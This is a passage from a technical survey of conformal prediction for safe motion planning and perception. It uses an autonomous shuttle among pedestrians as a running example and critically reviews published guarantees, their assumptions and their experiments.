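If every prediction set contains the true value, then the true values are one of the combinations the sets allow. An action that is safe for all combinations is therefore safe for the true one, and no hazard occurs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a constraint on the planner's optimisation, requiring the planned path to be safe for every trajectory in the prediction set.

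The lemma contains no probabilities. They come in when the engineer asks what must have gone wrong in a run that did end in a hazard. If the planner's software does what it should, such a run contains either a miss or a step with no safe action. Hence

P(hazard) ≤ P(at least one miss) + P(no safe action at some step).

The bound holds regardless of how the two events depend on each other. It covers only hazards that follow from the values in the sets, assuming a correct model of how the shuttle moves, so brake failure needs a separate term. The bound can also be very loose, because it counts every harmless miss as a hazard.

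Most published theorems assume that a safe action always exists, which removes the last term. Discarding the runs in which the planner found no safe action doesn't have the same effect. Suppose at most 5% of all runs contain a miss, and the planner finds a safe action at every step in only half of all runs. The misses may all fall in that half, so up to 10% of the runs that are kept could end in a hazard.

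### A safety margin equal to the radius

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to a vehicle among pedestrians. Its planner uses model predictive control. At each time step, it computes commands for several steps ahead, applies only the first, and plans again from new observations. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' positions at each future step.

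A constraint function c(x, y) describes safety, where x is the vehicle's state and y a pedestrian's position. The vehicle is safe when c(x, y) ≥ 0. If the shuttle must stay 2 metres away from a pedestrian, c is the distance between them minus 2 metres. The planner does not know y, only the prediction ŷ and the calibrated radius C of the region around it. It therefore imposes the stricter constraint

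c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·C,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of c, a limit on how much c can change per metre that the pedestrian moves. For a distance, L is 1. With a radius of 0.8 metres, the shuttle must stay 2.8 metres from the predicted position. If the pedestrian is inside the region, then

c(x, y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L‖y − ŷ‖ ≥ L·C − L·C = 0,

so the vehicle is safe. The same device works for the shuttle's own hazard, the inability to stop in time. There, c is the distance to the pedestrian minus the braking distance at the current speed. L remains 1, because the braking distance does not depend on where the pedestrian is.

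Lindemann and colleagues calibrate a separate radius for every combination of present time and future time. For each combination, a recorded trajectory's score is the prediction error, or the largest error if there are several pedestrians. They calibrate each radius at α/T so that, by a union bound over time, the probability of a violation in a run of T steps is at most α.

Their closed-loop theorem states that the vehicle satisfies c ≥ 0 at all T steps with probability at least 1 − α if two assumptions hold. First, the planner's optimisation must be feasible at every step, meaning that some sequence of commands meets all the constraints. Second, the vehicle's behaviour must not change the distribution of the pedestrians' trajectories.

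The proof uses only the one-step-ahead prediction regions, because the planner replaces the rest of each plan before carrying it out. The later steps matter for feasibility, since a planner that looks only one step ahead can steer into a position where no safe command remains. Lindemann and colleagues warn of this for short horizons. Very long horizons lead to large regions and detours. Lindemann and colleagues consider feasibility a reasonable assumption if the pedestrians' positions change little from one step to the next.

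### Two experiments with pedestrians

The first test used the ORCA crowd simulator, with three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 time steps and α = 0.05. In 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), the regions computed at the start contained the pedestrians throughout. This figure measures the coverage of regions fixed at time zero, not how often the replanning vehicle stayed safe. It also shows that the union bound was cautious, since the target was 95%. Replanning reduced the average cost, which penalises speed, to 367, compared with 414 for carrying out the first plan to the end.

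For the second test, Lindemann and colleagues drove a car through an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. They had 1,500 calibration trajectories. The car planned twice a second for 30 seconds, looking five seconds ahead, and violated the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. They take this as confirmation of the theorem, but the experiment departed from the theorem in three ways:

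| The theorem requires | The CARLA experiment used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration at α/T, with T = 60 for this mission | α/30 | The union bound over 60 steps gives 10% instead of 5% |
| A separate radius for each time step | The smallest radius found at any time step, for each look-ahead | Regions at other times may be too small |
| The tightened safety constraint at every step | Slack variables, which allow the planner to relax the constraint | The proof does not apply to a step that uses the slack |

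Lindemann and colleagues attribute the shorter T to limited calibration data. Their 1,500 trajectories would have been enough for a finite radius at 0.05/60, which needs 1,199, but that radius would have been the largest error in the calibration set. Taking the smallest radius did no visible harm, since the one-step regions covered the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, above the 99.83% that the calibration level requires.

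The slack variables are the most serious departure. They were included because the planner's simple model of the car did not match the simulated car, and they keep the optimisation feasible by giving up the property the lemma depends on. The 100 runs are still direct evidence about this car. One violation in 100 independent runs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 4.7% on the violation rate, without any conformal argument. But the pedestrians' trajectories came from a test set collected beforehand, so neither experiment could show what happens when pedestrians react to the vehicle.

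### A robot that changes what it sees

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the vehicle knows the pedestrians' current positions. When a camera is used to estimate them, the vehicle's own behaviour affects the errors in those estimates, even if no pedestrian reacts to the vehicle. The size of the calibrated sets affects the path the planner chooses, and the path affects what the camera sees. Enlarging the sets can therefore send the vehicle along different paths, where the detector may make errthat the calibration data did not contain.

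Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence* and remove it by choosing a different score. Their robot walks through a room of chairs, and a pre-trained network called 3DETR draws three-dimensional boxes around them. Each calibration case is a whole room. For each room, they compute the detector's output from every robot position and record the smallest enlargement of the boxes that encloses all visible chairs from all positions. Enlarging the boxes in a new room by the calibration quantile of these values then encloses all visible chairs, with the chosen probability, wherever the robot goes. The planner's choice of path cannot invalidate this guarantee, because the score already accounts for errors from every position.

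The guarantee for all positions at once also lets the robot shrink its obstacles as it moves, without increasing the probability of error. The robot keeps on its map only the parts of the room that every enlarged detection so far has marked as occupied. If every detection encloses the chairs, so does their intersection. With a separate guarantee for each step, a miss at any one step could erase part of a chair from the map.

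In practice, "all positions" meant 2,000 sampled configurations, the same ones the motion planner uses. Dixit and colleagues calibrated on 400 simulated rooms of 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs, with a permitted failure rate of 15%. They used the stricter calibration that protects against unlucky calibration data with 99% confidence. The planner rejects any action that would make a collision unavoidable and treats hidden areas as unknown, so chairs outside the camera's view do not count as misses.

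Using the worst case over positions left the planner less free space, because it required an enlargement of 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a baseline that averaged errors over rooms and positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, the baseline treated part of a chair as free space in 54% of runs and collided in 14%. The worst-case method had no such errors and no collisions.

Dixit and colleagues then changed only how strongly the planner favoured progress towards the goal. For the baseline, this raised the share of runs with misdetections to 64% but lowered the share with collisions to 2%. After the change, the calibrated method had misdetections in 2% of runs and still had no collisions.

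The study also tested a four-legged robot in 30 real rooms. The robot was safe in 90% of them, against a target of 85%, whereas the baseline collided in half. Thirty trials are too few to establish that the robot meets the target, since three failures in 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs, more than most calibration rooms, so they were not a random sample from the calibration distribution. The result is better treated as evidence that a large margin carries over to harder rooms than as a test of the theorem.

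In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues also take a worst case over positions, but in a different order. They place a grid over the vehicle's possible states. At each grid point, they collect repeated noisy measurements and compute a conformal radius. The largest radius, plus an allowance for states between grid points, bounds the estimation error in any given state with probability 1 − α. A controller then chooses commands that keep the vehicle safe for any state within a distance Δ of the estimate. The vehicle must measure its state again before its movement could push the error above Δ.

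The order of taking the worst error and computing the quantile matters because a guarantee for each position is weaker than a guarantee for all positions together. Suppose a room has 20 viewpoints and the detector fails from each of them in a different 5% of rooms. The radius can then cover 95% of rooms at each viewpoint even though the detector fails from some viewpoint in every room. Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the worst error in each room before computing the quantile. Yang and colleagues compute the quantiles first, so their guarantee applies to one control interval at a time and falls to (1 − α)^m over m intervals. With α = 0.05 and 60 intervals, the guarantee is less than 5%.

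Dixit and colleagues' method does not yet apply to the shuttle because it handles only stationary obstacles, and they leave moving ones to future work. A chair has one true position in each room, but a pedestrian's position and visibility change during the crossing. The score would therefore have to cover every position of the shuttle at every moment of the crossing.

### Sets and probabilities in a model of the system

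Distances and radii suit a planner that steers through open space. If the system has a limited number of states and actions, engineers can instead compute in advance which actions are safe in each state. A filter called a shield then blocks the unsafe actions while the system runs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with prediction sets. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the prediction set, as the lemma requires.

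In the example, an aircraft follows the centreline of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator standing in for the aircraft. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate which of 15 states the aircraft is in, where each state combines one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. The aircraft can go left, right or straight on, and each command has a small chance of producing a different movement. For each state and action, a program called a model checker computes the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far in the next few steps, assuming later actions are chosen to minimise that probability. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most λ.

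Because the aircraft's movement is random, an allowed action can still lead to failure, so the lemma must also account for λ. Scarbro and colleagues prove that an aircraft that has perfect perception and never runs out of allowed actions fails within n′ steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n′. At λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, this upper bound is 96% for 30 steps. Lowering it to 5% would require a λ of about 0.0017.

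They have no theorem for the whole run when perception is imperfect. They would like to guarantee at least that each permitted action is acceptable with probability 1 − α, but they cannot yet prove this because the calibration images showed the aircraft in randomly chosen positions, whereas the shield steers it into some positions more often than others. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly on data from the shielded system but do not test this. Their evidence therefore comes from model checking, with a table of measured perception errors in place of the camera and the network. There, conformal sets generally reduced the probability of failure compared with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate.

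Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, also use a model checker, but they pass it ranges of detection probabilities instead of prediction sets. Their system is a car that brakes when it detects a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and proceed in three steps:

1. Estimate the detection probability in each bin, with a confidence interval. If there are |S| bins and the whole result should hold with confidence 1 − α, each interval gets an error probability of α/|S|.
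2. Widen each interval to allow for change within the bin, because the detector performs better at the near edge than at the far edge. A logistic regression fitted to all the data supplies the amount.
3. Have the model checker find the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision that is consistent with these intervals and with the car's dynamics.

This avoids the biggest weakness of the lemma, which treats any miss as a potential hazard. A car that misses an obstacle 50 metres away has many more chances to detect it, and the model includes them. But the model needs a stronger assumption about the errors. It draws each detection independently, with a probability that depends on the car's current state, so it cannot represent a cause, such as low sun, that blinds the detector for several seconds.

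Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. They estimated detection probabilities from 181,000 data points in 500 drives at constant speed, then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 runs, which puts the collision probability between 62% and 70%. The method's range contained this interval at every bin width. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for small bins, and an earlier method without confidence intervals never contained it.

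A correct prediction that a system is dangerous is useful in a safety case, but the guarantee assumes that the logistic regression captures at least as much change within each bin as actually occurs. Cleaveland and colleagues find this largely true in their tests but do not prove it. The 181,000 data points also come from only 500 drives, so the confidence intervals are too narrow if frames from the same drive depend on each other.

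### Ignored, empty and oversized sets

A prediction set's coverage remains valid even if no planner uses the set. Dixit and colleagues tested a planner with the raw boxes from 3DETR, in rooms with a single chair directly between the robot and its goal. All the methods they compared used the same safe planner, so only the boxes differed. The planner missed the target of 85% safe runs with the raw boxes and with the averaged calibration, but met it with the worst-case enlargement. An engineer who finds a conformal guarantee in a safety case should therefore check whether the planner's constraints include the radius. A set that only appears on the operator's display or lowers a confidence score does not satisfy the lemma.

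A classifier's prediction set is empty when no label scores below the threshold, and this counts as a miss. A planner that looks for actions "safe for every member of the set" will then accept every action, because an empty set has no member for which an action could be unsafe. The software has to treat an empty set as an alarm or replace it with the set of all labels. The shuttle's detector does not have this problem because its sets are discs around an estimated position, which are never empty.

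Sets that are too large leave the planner with no action. Scarbro and colleagues measured this at three coverage levels. At 95% coverage, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets contained so many states that the shield often blocked every action, and the aircraft completed fewer runs than without conformal sets. The probability of failure fell, but partly because the analysis ends a run when the aircraft gets stuck, so the aircraft can no longer leave the taxiway in that run.

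A smaller α therefore does not always improve the bound on P(hazard). Suppose the shuttle has no safe action in 1% of runs when α = 5% per run, and in 20% of runs when α = 0.5%. Reducing α then raises the bound from 6% (5% + 1%) to 20.5% (0.5% + 20%). Engineers have to consider both terms when choosing α, and they can only estimate the second by running the planner with the sets. They should do this on data that was not used for calibration.

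A better predictor reduces both terms. Dixit and colleagues split 400 rooms between fine-tuning the detector and calibrating it. With 200 rooms for each, the enlargement was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. With 300 for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%, because a small calibration set requires a more cautious quantile.

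### Fallback manoeuvres

A real shuttle has to do something when no action is safe for the whole set. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, going straight on, halting or alerting a human operator, but they do not model any of these. With a fallback in place, the bound becomes

P(hazard) ≤ P(at least one miss) + P(no safe action, and the fallback leads to a hazard).

If the shuttle has no safe action in 10% of crossings and emergency braking leads to a hazard in 2% of those cases, the fallback contributes 0.2 percentage points instead of 10. The 2% must come from situations in which the shuttle would use the fallback, because tests of hard braking on an empty track don't show how often it leads to a hazard with a lorry close behind and passengers standing in the aisle. The original constraint may also not cover these hazards. For example, a planner that only checks its distance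 from pedestrians doesn't account for the lorry.

Stopping works well as a fallback for the robot among chairs. The robot never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable, and because the chairs don't move, a path that was safe a second ago is still safe.

Pedestrians move, so the shuttle would have to check its fallback against their future positions. One option is to require every plan to end in a stop and, if replanning fails, to carry out the rest of the previous plan. But the previous plan relies on prediction regions for several steps ahead, which the closed-loop theorem of Lindemann and colleagues does not cover. With 60 time steps and ten-step plans, the argument has to cover 600 regions instead of 60. Under the union bound at α = 0.05, this increases the smallest usable calibration set from 1,199 trajectories to 11,999.

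### Pedestrians who react to the shuttle

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the vehicle does not affect the pedestrians, which they regard as approximately true for a cautious car. The assumption is doubtful at a crossing, where people watch the approaching vehicle to decide whether to walk. If the engineers recalibrate and change the planner, pedestrians may behave differently, and the new radius would then no longer fit their behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this circularity by updating the planner in small steps and enlarging the radius to allow for each change.

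The procedure works in rounds. In round j, the vehicle follows a policy π_j, here a fixed sequence of commands, which the planner has computed for a safety radius r_j.

1. Run the policy n times and record how the pedestrians move.
2. Calibrate on these runs to obtain q_j, the radius that would have been enough under the current policy. The score is the largest prediction error in the whole run, so no sum over time steps is necessary.
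3. Choose the next radius so that r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖, where β limits how many metres a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the commands.
4. Compute the new policy for this radius and repeat.

The third step refers to a policy that does not exist yet, because the planner needs the radius to compute it. One solution is to search numerically for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. The other assumes that the planner's commands change by at most a fixed amount per metre of radius. Multiplying that amount by β gives a single number κ, the strength of the feedback between the radius and the pedestrians. If κ < 1 and q_j is no larger than r_j, the next radius is

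r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ r_j) / (1 + κ).

With r_0 = 2 metres, q_0 = 1 metre and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 metres. Pure recalibration would reduce it to 1 metre immediately, without accounting for how pedestrians respond to the bolder driving that a smaller radius permits.

The theorem guarantees that each new policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, if the planner finds a feasible plan. It also requires an initial radius known to be safe, which can be very large.

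In a simulation with a car and one pedestrian who moves away from it, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set α = 0.1 and used 1,000 runs per round. The robust method maintained its coverage while the radius shrank to 0.78 metres. When they recalibrated without the extra allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius settled. A radius calibrated only once, at about 0.54 metres, also had coverage near zero. A coverage miss is not a collision, and many of these misses are harmless because the pedestrian moves away from the car. Pedestrians who speed up to cross in front of the car would be a harder test.

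A second simulation had one drone flying among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, and no method caused a collision, including those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little with the policy. The experiment also went beyond the theory by using κ = 0.6, although the proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third, and by taking the largest of five radii, each calibrated for one drone at 90%. Taking the largest radius guarantees 90% coverage for each drone separately, but only 50% for all five together under the union bound.

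This scheme needs a lot of data when the target is strict. The calibration subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α to guard against unlucky data. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the result is positive only if n is at least 14,979, and every policy update requires a new set of runs. Like Luo and colleagues' estimate, the formula overstates how much data is needed. With 299 independent runs, the engineers could instead take the largest score and add the allowance for the policy change to it.

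It is harder to show that real pedestrians satisfy the limit β, which requires that a small change in the shuttle's commands produce only a small change in a person's path. A pedestrian at the kerb either goes or waits, and a slightly slower approach by the shuttle can change that decision. The two resulting paths are several metres apart after a few seconds. A β large enough to include such decisions would push κ above 1 for all but the least responsive planners, and the update formula would then no longer apply.

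## Adding up miscoverage over time

To use the soundness lemma, the engineers need the probability of at least one miss in a whole crossing, but calibration gives the probability of a miss at just one of its 60 time steps. The calculations below are for one of the shuttle's three modules, and covering all three requires a further sum.

### The union bound

Let M be the number of steps in a crossing at which the module misses, and let p_t be the probability of a miss at step t. Define a second variable that equals 1 if the crossing contains any miss and 0 otherwise. This variable never exceeds M, so its expected value, which is the probability of at least one miss, cannot exceed the expected value of M:

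P(at least one miss in T steps) ≤ E[M] = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

The bound holds whether or not the misses are independent, because expected values always add. If the engineers calibrate every step at a miscoverage level of δ/T, the levels sum to δ, and all T sets contain their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

Dividing a 5% limit per crossing equally among the shuttle's 60 steps allows a miss probability of 1/1200 per step. If each crossing had misses at either all 60 steps or none, the probability of at least one miss in a crossing would be 1/1200, or 0.08%. If no crossing had more than one miss, it would be 5%. If misses were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − 1/1200)⁶⁰ = 4.88%, so proving independence would barely lower the 5% bound.

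The main drawback is the amount of data needed. With the minimum of 1,199 calibration crossings, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so a single sprinting pedestrian or labelling mistake can determine the radius. Using the second-largest error instead requires 2,399 crossings.

### Whole crossings as calibration cases

The 1,199 cases must be independent crossings, because frames from the same crossing are not exchangeable. For step t, the calibration scores are the errors at step t in each recorded crossing, and the error at step t in the new crossing is exchangeable with them.

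Suppose the engineers count frames instead. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 900 frames in a 30-second approach, so two approaches yield 1,800 frames, apparently more than enough. At a level of 1/1200, the calibration rule selects the largest error in the two approaches. By the same rank argument that proves conformal coverage, a third approach has a one-in-three chance of containing a larger error than any in the first two, not the 5% chance the engineers would have claimed.

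### One score for a whole crossing

The union bound becomes unnecessary if the engineers reduce each crossing to a single number before they calibrate. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, use the joint score

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the prediction error at step t and the w_t are weights. Split conformal prediction gives a threshold C that R stays below with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, every weighted error is at most C, so the true position lies within C/w_t of the predicted one at all T steps. At δ = 5%, 19 crossings are enough for a finite radius. With 1,199 crossings, C is the 1,140th smallest score, and the 59 most extreme crossings no longer affect it.

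The errors are weighted because they usually grow the further ahead the model predicts. With equal weights, the last step would nearly always determine R, and the first step's region would be as wide as the last step's. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights, constrained to sum to 1, that minimise the (1 − δ) quantile of R on a separate set of trajectories. Without that constraint, the optimiser could set every weight to zero, which makes R zero and the radii infinite.

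Cleaveland and colleagues make this problem solvable with two reformulations. First, they write the quantile as the solution of a small linear optimisation problem, then replace that problem with its optimality conditions. Some of these conditions require the product of two non-negative variables to be zero, which is the kind of constraint that defines a linear complementarity program. Second, they require only that R be at least as large as each weighted error, and prove that the minimum stays the same. This avoids the yes-or-no variable that encoding the maximum exactly would need for every step of every trajectory.

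They then calibrate C on the remaining trajectories, because the first set has already influenced the score.

The choice of objective affects which radii shrink. If r_t = C/w_t is the radius at step t, the constraint on the weights gives C = 1/(1/r₁ + … + 1/r_T), which is the harmonic mean of the radii divided by T. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest radii, so the method tends to shrink the radii at steps where the predictor is already accurate. In one pedestrian run, the radius at the last step was 18 times that at the first. A planner that has difficulty with the later steps might need a different objective.

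Cleaveland and colleagues compared the joint score with the union bound at δ = 5%, averaging over 100 random splits of the data:

| | Pedestrians in the ORCA simulator | Simulated F16 avoiding the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantity | Position, 20 steps over 2.5 seconds | Altitude, 25 steps over 2.5 seconds |
| Calibration trajectories | 646, of which 50 set the weights | 1,000, of which 100 to 400 set the weights |
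| Whole trajectories covered, joint score | 95.58% | 95.3% |
| Whole trajectories covered, union bound | 99.45% | 99.3% |

The joint score also gave smaller regions in both studies. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the sizes but do not report them as numbers. The reduction was greater for pedestrians, which they attribute to a longer tail of large errors. The union bound is especially sensitive to such a tail because, at a level of 0.05/20 and with no more than 646 trajectories, it must use the largest calibration error at every step.

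The joint score gives smaller regions partly because it uses up a safety margin that the union bound leaves. Both methods limit the share of trajectories with a miss to 5%, but the actual share on the pedestrian data was about 0.55% with the union bound and 4.4% with the joint score. A shuttle that switches to the joint score at the same δ will pass closer to pedestrians, and its prediction regions will fail to contain them more often. The engineers could instead use the joint score to claim a smaller δ with regions of similar size, if they have enough crossings for calibration.

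In the F16 study, using 400 trajectories instead of 100 for the weights made the regions slightly smaller but increased the standard deviation of the coverage from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points, because fewer trajectories remained for calibrating C. In both studies, the predictions cover 2.5 seconds from a single moment. The same formula works for the 60 one-step errors of a shuttle that replans throughout a crossing, but Cleaveland and colleagues left combining the method with a planner to future work.

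### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on a vehicle's state, such as its position or speed, than on how long it has been driving. A camera image blurs at high speed, and a laser scanner may give poor readings near a corner. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced error bounds that vary with the system's state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended them to states with several dimensions.

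They divide the possible states into M regions. The score for a region is the largest perception error in a trajectory while the system is inside it, and each region gets its own permitted probability α_i. A union bound then adds M terms instead of T. For the shuttle, five zones of distance from the crossing would replace 60 time steps:

| Method, at δ = 5% per crossing | Level for each calibrated score | Fewest calibration crossings |
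|---|---|---|
| Union bound over 60 steps | 1/1200 | 1,199 |
| Union bound over five zones | 1/100 | 99 |
| One joint score | 1/20 | 19, plus those that set the weights |

Geng and colleagues feed the bounds into reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach given its equations of motion and a limit on its perception error. A trajectory can leave the computed sets only after an error exceeds its bound, so if the sets contain no unsafe state, the whole trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The calibration trajectories must come from the same controller. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions on separate data. It emphasizes frequently visited regions and early steps, because early errors grow as the analysis proceeds.

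The first test was Mountain Car, a simulated car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. Over 90 steps, the best version with seven regions had a total reachable-set size of 4.360, 21% smaller than the 5.508 of the best time-weighted version. It took about 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the time-weighted version. With two regions, the sets were nearly twice the size of the time-weighted ones.

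On a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the gain nearly disappeared. The regions reduced the total area over 50 steps only from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres, although the proven distance from the wall rose from 20.0 to 21.0 centimetres. Geng and colleagues picked the best of many partitions but the best of only a few time-weighted baselines, so a half-percent difference in area means little. Actual coverage with the regions was about 97%, because the union bound over regions is still somewhat loose.

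### Conformal reachability for unknown dynamics

Geng and colleagues know the equations of motion and calibrate only the perception error. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) work without known equations. They train a neural network to predict the next state and apply it repeatedly to predict K steps ahead. They then calibrate the error at each step on trajectories of the real system, which gives a region around each prediction. A starting state counts as verified if none of its K regions touches an unsafe state. During controller training, they reward controllers whose predicted regions are safe and gradually increase K.

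On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the verified guarantee extended to at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20. In some of the drone tasks, two comparison methods gave guarantees that extended as far, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

The certified probability is lower than "verified safety" suggests. Ma and colleagues allow a 10% chance of a miss per trajectory and check 2,000 starting states. Their theorem gives

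P(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ′)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ′),

where v is the verified share of the N starting states and δ′ is the permitted chance of an unrepresentative sample. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.05, the result is at most 83%, even if every starting state passes. The theorem also assumes coverage for each fixed starting state, which split conformal prediction doesn't provide. Adding the probability of an unverified start to the probability of a miss would avoid this assumption at almost no cost.

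Ma and colleagues tried both the union bound and the weighted joint score and got mostly the same results, though the union bound did better on one drone task. They attribute the similarity to the errors being similar at all steps, which made the best weights nearly equal. This can't be the whole explanation, because even with equal weights the joint score uses the 90th percentile of the largest error, whereas at K = 50 the union bound uses the 99.8th percentile at each step. More probably, both sets of regions stayed clear of the unsafe states on most starts, and the distance by which they cleared them doesn't affect whether a start passes.

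### Adaptive conformal inference

All these methods require the new trajectory to resemble the calibration trajectories. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without this assumption by adjusting the level after each prediction. Let α be the target and α_t the level in use at step t, and let err_t be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

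where γ is a step size, 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 5%, each miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and enlarges the next set. Each success raises the level by 0.00025, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. When α_t falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so α_t never falls below −γ. For the mirror-image reason it never exceeds 1 + γ. The total of the updates is therefore limited, which gives

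| (average of err_t over T steps) − α | ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose. In a test on stock-market volatility, a fixed level failed to cover the swings in Fannie Mae's share price during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive level kept its coverage over two-year windows close to the target.

A single crossing is far too short for this guarantee to be useful. With T = 60, γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 5%, the right-hand side is 3.2, so the guarantee would hold even if every step were a miss. The right-hand side falls to one percentage point only after 19,100 steps, or 318 crossings. *SPLICE* (2026), which fills gaps in time series, gives similar figures for its own settings. Its margin is 4.6 percentage points after 2,184 hourly steps and drops below one point only after 9,980. Larger values of γ reduce the number of steps needed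 but make the sets fluctuate more.

Even when the average is right, it doesn't limit the misses in any one crossing. Suppose the shuttle completes 19 crossings without a miss and then misses at all 60 steps of the twentieth. That makes 60 misses in 1,200 steps, exactly 5%. The update rule permits this sequence. The 1,140 successes raise α_t from 0.05 to 0.335, which shrinks the sets, and the 60 misses bring it back to 0.05. A long run without misses therefore leaves the shuttle with its smallest sets when a difficult crossing begins. The rule also counts only the misses that the system later discovers. A pedestrian who is never detected adds no error, and the sets continue to shrink.

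*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses adaptive prediction regions in a model predictive controller. Unlike the fixed radius in Lindemann and colleagues' controller, these regions allow for pedestrians who react to the vehicle. The stated aim was a safety probability of at least 1 − δ at every time step, but the theorem guarantees this only on average over time, and only if the planner always finds a feasible plan. In 1,000 simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee at δ = 5%, the planner remained feasible in 80.9% of runs. The drone avoided the frisbee in all of those, but the success rate excludes the other 19.1%. Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasible runs to sudden jumps in the size of the sets when the step size is too large.

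Some later work defines safety by an average over time. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) requires a robot among pedestrians to keep its distance with a given probability, averaged over an unlimited run. At 95%, a shuttle could meet this requirement and still be too close to somebody for half an hour in every ten hours. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) argues that a system must control the cost of violations as well as their frequency, which addresses part of the problem.

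*When World Models Lie* (2026) comes closer to a statement about a single run. It caps the adaptive radius at a value calibrated on whole trajectories and, with probability 1 − α_cal, bounds the fraction of missed steps in a new trajectory. The bound is the sum of the target α, a calibration tolerance, and the same slowly shrinking term as before. For a 60-step crossing with α = 5% and a large step size of 0.1, the bound is 22.5% even without the calibration tolerance, which allows 13 missed steps, while the soundness lemma requires zero.

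Cleaveland and colleagues consider such long-run guarantees insufficient for self-driving cars. The adaptive rule can still be useful for the shuttle as an addition to a fixed radius. If the rule can only enlarge the calibrated regions, the guarantee per crossing still holds under the original assumptions, and the shuttle becomes more cautious when conditions change.

### Operation without a time limit

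A whole-trajectory guarantee covers only one trajectory. If each crossing contains a miss with probability at most δ, the union bound on the probability of at least one miss in N crossings is Nδ. At δ = 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 crossings and is no longer informative. If the crossings are independent and each has exactly a 5% chance of a miss, the probability of at least one miss is 64% after 20 crossings and 99.4% after 100. With a smaller δ, it takes more crossings to reach the same figures.

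The widest finite radius that calibration allows has the same problem. Suppose the engineers set C to the largest joint score in n recorded crossings. At least one of the next N crossings then contains a miss exactly when the largest of all n + N scores is among the new ones. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the probability of this is

N / (n + N).

With 1,199 recorded crossings, the chance of at least one miss in the next 1,199 is 50%. To keep that chance at 5%, the engineers need 19 recorded crossings for every crossing in service. Updating C after each crossing in service doesn't reduce the chance, because the first miss occurs at the same crossing either way.

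A guarantee for unlimited operation would need an error limit that holds with certainty. The pedestrian's movement has one, since nobody can run more than about seven metres in half a second, and Dixit and colleagues cap their adaptive regions with a limit of this kind. But there is no such limit for a detector that may miss the pedestrian altogether. A limit on the number of hazards per hour is a weaker requirement, because it allows failures and restricts only how often they occur.

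## Adding up miscoverage across modules

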